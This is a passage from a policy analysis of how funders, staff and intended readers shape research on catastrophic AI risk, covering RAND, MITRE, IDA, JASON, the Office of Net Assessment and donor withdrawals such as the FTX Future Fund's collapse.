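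| Report | Date | Who is behind it | Question | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure* | April 2024 | RAND's homeland security FFRDC | How will AI affect infrastructure over ten years? | Those of narrow AI |
| *Catalyzing Crisis* | June 2024 | CNAS | Which AI catastrophes matter for national security? | Catastrophic AI risks in general |
| *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* | October 2024 | Department of Homeland Security (payer) | How serious are six global dangers? | Extinction and loss of control |
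| *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | RAND, at a researcher's suggestion | Could AI kill everyone? | Extinction |
| *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness* | 2025 | RAND | How should governments prepare for AI incidents? | Loss of control |
| *Converging Risks* | May 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | How does AI change other global risks? | Biological, cyber and nuclear |
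| *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* | May 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | What should policymakers know? | Weapons, cyberattacks and fake media |
| *A Formal Model* | 2026 | RAND | How does AI erode human agency? | Gradual loss of control |
| *Winning the AI Pentathlon* | July 2026 | RAND | What makes a national AI strategy last? | Those of advanced AI and AI agents |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* | September 2026 | RAND's donor-supported AI center | How can the United States keep an advantage? | Those of superintelligence |

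For most of these reports, the table lists the organization that produced the work, which may not be the one that paid for it. A report listed under "RAND" could have been funded by a gift, investment income or a federal client.

Disclaimers reveal little about a funder's influence. The federal assessment says its results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026) has a similar disclaimer about the foundation. Both disclaimers may be accurate, but neither explains who chose the authors or the questions.

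### Payer, staff or reader

These reports are too few to show whether the payer affects what is published about catastrophic risk. In its two reports, the homeland security center expected AI to remain limited for years, while several of the other reports take superintelligence or loss of control seriously. But both of the center's reports date from 2024, and all the others except the CNAS primer came out in 2025 or 2026, when AI was much more capable. That alone could explain the difference, and the primer is not enough to separate the effect of the payer from the effect of the date.

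Some evidence also contradicts the idea that government money makes researchers complacent and other money makes them alarmed. The federal assessment listed a pause in AI development as an option. Vermeer, who started his own project, argued in his article against shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits. The superintelligence paper is about American advantage, a subject the military might have paid to study. The federal assessment and Vermeer's team both concluded that existing nuclear arsenals probably couldn't cause extinction. They may have agreed because Moon worked on both projects.

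The effect of staff expertise is also hard to separate from the effect of the funder, because the same people worked on several of the reports. In a March 2024 newsletter, for example, RAND quoted Benjamin Boudreaux as worrying less about a sudden disaster than about AI as a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and human agency. He then worked on the federal assessment's general chapters, and in 2026 he and Moon published their model of that slow decline. He seems to have held this view before both reports. The assessment mentions the same danger, but it covered six global dangers and had much less room for this one.

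Jonathan Welburn of RAND, who spoke on the same panel as Boudreaux, was more worried that AI would increase inequality. A sponsor or donor could therefore get very different reports from RAND by choosing one researcher over the other, without asking either to change their findings. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists thanks its nuclear and AI teams for their help with *Converging Risks*, and a report they worked on was always likely to discuss nuclear weapons.

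The intended reader probably explains more of the difference. The law called for an assessment to help emergency planners compare six dangers, so RAND used the same format for all of them and gave AI one chapter out of ten. The Federation of American Scientists wrote its guide for policymakers who may know little about AI, and kept to dangers those readers already worry about. Vermeer wanted to settle an argument about extinction and had a whole report in which to do it.

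A federal sponsor usually chooses the reader as well as the question, so differences in audience also reflect who pays for the research. FEMA was both a client and a reader of the 2024 assessment. CAST researchers funded by gifts have more freedom to choose whom they want to persuade.

The 2024 assessment is a partial exception to RAND's rule that research on the newest questions needs donors, because a federal client asked about the end of civilization. However, the client asked only because of an act of Congress, and the assessment covered loss of control of AI in just two paragraphs. Later reports examined loss of control in more detail, and RAND may have paid for them with gifts, its own money or federal money.

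Ten reports are too few to prove any of these explanations right, especially since they aren't a random sample. The two that are clearly from an FFRDC both come from the same RAND center, so they reveal little about how MITRE or the Energy Department's laboratories would treat the subject. The sample also excludes classified studies. If the Pentagon has an alarming study on losing control of its AI agents, the public record understates federal researchers' concern.

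A fairer test would be to ask both sides the same question at the same time. The Department of Homeland Security could pay its center for a new AI chapter while a foundation paid a think tank to answer the same questions, using the same definitions and public evidence. Any remaining differences could not be due to the date or the question, though they would still partly reflect the choice of authors. The next assessment isn't due until December 2033, but the department could legally start sooner.

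## What happened when funders withdrew

A research organization can lose its funding because it published something the funder disliked, or because the funder cut its own budget, changed its interests or went bankrupt. Researchers may lose their jobs in any of these cases, but only the first is punishment. Funders rarely say they are punishing anyone, so outsiders have to look at the timing, what else the funder cut, and whether the official reason is consistent with the funder's financial accounts.

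### RAND's layoffs

RAND laid off 192 people in October 2025, including 73 of about 800 at its headquarters, according to Casuso's *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (2025). Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, a summary of a newspaper story, puts the cut at more than 11% of RAND's staff worldwide. Those 192 people would be only 8% of the 2,396 employees listed in RAND's 2023 tax documents. But tax forms count everyone who worked there at any time in the year, so RAND may have had only about 1,700 employees when it made the cut.

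RAND's spokesman gave no reason except that RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years ago. In its filing with the state, RAND mentioned changes in the research environment, which could mean federal budget cuts or many other things.

RAND's costs appear to have grown faster than its income, according to its accounts. In the fiscal year that ended three weeks before the layoffs, RAND earned about $426 million from contracts and grants, almost unchanged from the year before, while its spending rose 17% to $544 million. Gifts nearly tripled, but donors had restricted most of that money. Excluding restricted money, RAND ran a deficit of $13 million, after a surplus of $27 million the year before. RAND could therefore lay off social scientists even though gifts had risen.

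Revenue from all of RAND's contracts fell by about $18 million. Combined federal spending at its FFRDCs rose slightly, from $234.6 million to $236.5 million, so the losses probably came from its other clients.

None of this looks like punishment for a finding. RAND may have expected its sponsors to order less work the next year, and the accounts wouldn't show that. But if the Pentagon was angry with RAND, that didn't stop it from awarding the $452.5 million task order nine months later.

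### Lobbying for the homeland security center

Federal spending at RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which produced the 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks, fell 27% in fiscal 2025, while RAND's other three centers, all defense centers, grew.

RAND hired the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs effective June 26, 2025, according to the firm's Senate filing (Mercury Public Affairs, 2026). Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, reports that RAND had done nearly all its own lobbying since 2002 and hired Mercury only for homeland security issues. One of the Mercury lobbyists, Bryan Lanza, had been a senior adviser to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. RAND also published a list of ways its centers had saved the government money, including at least $4 billion in savings that its homeland security center had recommended.

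RAND dropped Mercury on May 1, 2026, and Legis1 found no replacement firm and no visible result. The cost is uncertain. Legis1 gives a total of $538,000, but its quarterly figures add up to $400,000. Mercury has since amended its report for the last quarter of 2025 to show no activity, which might bring the total down to $270,000.

RAND had good reason to worry about the homeland security contract, because the department had already replaced one contractor. In 2016 it replaced an FFRDC run by the nonprofit Analytic Services with a new one run by RAND, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Wins $495 Million DHS Support Contract*. The department said it wanted to refocus the center, which suggests a change of priorities, but it may also have been dissatisfied with Analytic Services. RAND later won a renewal of up to five years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland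 Security FFRDC*. Since a sponsoring agreement can last at most five years, the next decision was probably due soon after RAND hired Mercury.

Lobbying to keep a contract is not improper, but it is awkward for a center to call the administration's AI policy dangerous while the center's parent is paying a former campaign adviser to win that administration over.

### Cancelled work at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses

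MITRE, which runs six federally funded research and development centers, told the state of Virginia in April 2025 that it would lay off 442 people by June. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, had recently claimed $28.5 million in savings from cancelling 11 MITRE contracts. The clients included the Internal Revenue Service, the National Institutes of Health and the Social Security Administration, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025). MITRE's centers serve some of these agencies, so they were probably doing part of the cancelled work.

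The cancellations can't explain all the layoffs. At the price the Pentagon paid its study centers in fiscal 2021, the $28.5 million in cancelled contracts would buy about 77 staff years, far fewer than the 442 jobs cut. MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, gave a more convincing explanation in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). He said that MITRE had drifted into consulting and was already returning to its core work when DOGE sped up the change, and that the new administration's priorities had reduced the work MITRE expected to get.

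Punishment seems unlikely, because DOGE was cutting contracts everywhere. The consulting firm Deloitte lost more than 100 contracts, worth over $300 million. MITRE may have lost more staff than the April notice suggested. JoJack put its workforce at 10,000, and five months later Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025) put it at about 8,000. But both are round numbers from company profiles, and the first may have been out of date.

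The Institute for Defense Analyses' loss of its weapons-testing work in 2025 is harder to classify. Its president told staff that the loss affected the whole institute. CBS News reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo ended all contractor support for the testing office, so he probably wasn't singling out the institute. But he also complained in the memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that some of the office's functions interfered with the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Part of a testing office's job is to delay weapons that don't work, so Hegseth seems to have objected to some of the work that produces unwelcome findings, though he may not have objected to any particular finding.

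An official who wants to deploy AI agents quickly can decide that testing shutdown procedures is redundant, which also saves money. He doesn't need to punish the researchers who say nobody can shut the agents down.

Unlike the institute, the testing office had some legal protection, since Congress created the office and no major weapon can go into full production without its approval. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. But the institute's main center spent 6% more federal money in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. Less than four months of fiscal 2025 came after the cuts, so the full effect would appear only in the 2026 figures.

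### JASON and the Office of Net Assessment

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have advised the government on defense since around 1960. It isn't an FFRDC, although MITRE managed its contract. On March 28, 2019, the Pentagon said it would not renew the contract, which expired that month. Congress and the public learned of this on April 9, when a congressman asked about it at a hearing (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

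The Pentagon said its requirements had changed, and news reports described the decision to drop JASON as a way to save money, according to Columbia Law School's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded*. JASON had spent decades telling officials about technical problems with their plans, so some of them may have welcomed the decision, though there is no direct evidence of that.

JASON survived because it had another client. Within weeks, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, agreed to fund the group until the end of January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Its $5 million contract paid for three studies on nuclear security, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reported. Members of Congress from both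 parties also asked the Pentagon to help find JASON a permanent home, in a letter quoted by FAS (2019). But the new client wanted studies of its own problems, so its money would not have paid for any AI study JASON might have been about to start for the Pentagon.

The Office of Net Assessment was part of the Pentagon, not a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). It studied how the military balance might change over 20 to 30 years and paid outside researchers for much of the work. CNAS (2025) says the office had about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to reassign the office's staff and cancel its contracts. He also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office to suit his priorities, according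 to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

The motive for the closure is disputed. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake*, an opinion article in The Hill, called the decision "vendetta-driven". The Pentagon said it was concentrating on the most urgent problems. Five weeks earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had accused the office of wasting money and asked for a list of the net assessments it had completed since 2007. His request was fair, given the office's name, and his concerns are a plausible reason for the closure other than revenge. But Hegseth's wish to rebuild the office around his own priorities suggests that he cared about its research topics as well as its spending.

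It isn't clear whether the Pentagon restored the Office of Net Assessment. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, describes it as restored with a smaller budget, but the Department of Defense's (2026) June list of officials puts Net Assessment under former and disestablished positions. The Pentagon may have revived the work without the director's post.

This was probably the most serious loss for research on catastrophic AI risk, even though the sums were small. According to The New York Times (2025), the office often took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do, and some of it produced no immediate results. An officer who couldn't persuade her boss to pay for a study of losing control of AI might have found funding there. An FFRDC's sponsoring agreement doesn't prevent such an office from closing.

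### When the donor goes bankrupt

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It funded work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term dangers, and committed about $160 million in its first several months. FTX ran out of money in early November. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, writing in a public letter that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

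FTX's grantees were in some ways worse off than a think tank that angers a donor, even though nobody was punishing them. Such a think tank usually keeps the money it has already received, but FTX's creditors wanted the grants returned because the company had made them while it owed billions to its customers. Effective Ventures, a charity group that housed several effective altruist organizations, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's lawyers also asked the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, for records of the $6.5 million it had received from FTX.

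Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply for help. But that same month it paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it reconsidered how selective to be, since more projects were now competing for less money. A researcher who had added FTX as a second donor, hoping to depend less on Open Philanthropy, now depended on it as much as before and faced more competition for funding.

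### When the donor loses interest

Donors can also withdraw while they still have plenty of money. In 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. One was whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, also lost Good Ventures' support. It appealed to the public for money at the end of the year and raised enough to continue.

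This case comes closer to punishment than FTX's collapse does. LessWrong's users often criticize Open Philanthropy, and some of what they write is embarrassing to be associated with. Dustin Moskovitz acknowledged that reputation was a factor, but also said he had limited time and energy to defend controversial grants. A donor can reasonably decline to pay for a forum that causes him trouble. The evidence doesn't settle whether any particular opinion on the forum affected the decision, since "reputation" could mean an unwelcome argument about AI as well as a scandal.

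### Notice, other payers and savings

A five-year agreement guarantees an FFRDC very little money, even though it sounds much safer than a grant. The Pentagon committed no funds when it awarded the National Defense Research Institute's previous contract, according to GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract*. Such an agreement makes it likely that offices will keep ordering studies, but any office can stop. The Institute for Defense Analyses had considered the loss of its testing work an "unlikely event" before it received the notice.

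| Who lost money | An FFRDC? | Notice | What replaced the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2025 | Runs six | Little for the contracts, two months for staff | Nothing specific; MITRE returned to its core work |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2025 | Runs three | Almost none | Nothing specific; it planned layoffs |
| JASON, 2019 | No | A few days | A different agency, within weeks |
| Office of Net Assessment's contractors, 2025 | Some may have been | None | Unknown |
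| Future Fund grantees, 2022 | No | A few days | Emergency grants for some |
| Lightcone, 2024 | No | Probably months | Public donations |

A multi-year grant can give more certainty than an FFRDC agreement if the donor pays most of it at the start. A think tank with four years of salaries already paid for can publish a report its donor hates and still have those years to find another donor. If the donor pays in yearly installments and can stop at any time, the think tank has about as much security as an FFRDC waiting for its next task order.

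Some grants are also less secure than they look because they come with conditions. At the end of fiscal 2025, RAND had $20.4 million in awards from foundations and other private funders that it couldn't yet count as income because it still had to meet the funders' conditions. If it failed to meet them, the funders could keep or recover the money. The conditions were mostly about completing particular research, so these awards were more like contracts than gifts.

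FFRDCs have an advantage when a funder cancels work because their contracts reimburse allowable costs. RAND reports that past terminations left it with no significant unpaid bills, whereas the Future Fund's grantees had to worry about paying back money they had already spent.

Limits on outside work make it harder in principle for an FFRDC to replace a lost funder, though the government is so large that one agency may want work that another has dropped. Federal funding for MITRE's widely used public catalog of software flaws nearly lapsed in April 2025. According to Virginia Business, members of the catalog's board had already spent a year planning to move it to an independent foundation. Think tanks can approach any donor, but most of the big donors in AI know each other, and their fortunes may depend on the same companies' share prices.

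Savings probably matter most, and RAND has far more than a typical think tank. In September 2025 it had $376 million that it could have used within a year, including investments its trustees control. That would have covered about eight months of its spending. It also had a $75 million line of credit. But it owed $85 million on its headquarters and had signed leases that will cost another $120 million by 2036.

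RAND could easily use these savings to protect a small group. If a sponsor angrily cancelled a three-person study of how to shut down AI agents, keeping the team would cost about $1.1 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the investments RAND's trustees control. A think tank with ten employees and six months of savings would have a much harder choice. The team's future would depend mainly on RAND's managers, who would have to justify paying for a study no client wanted so soon after laying off 192 people.
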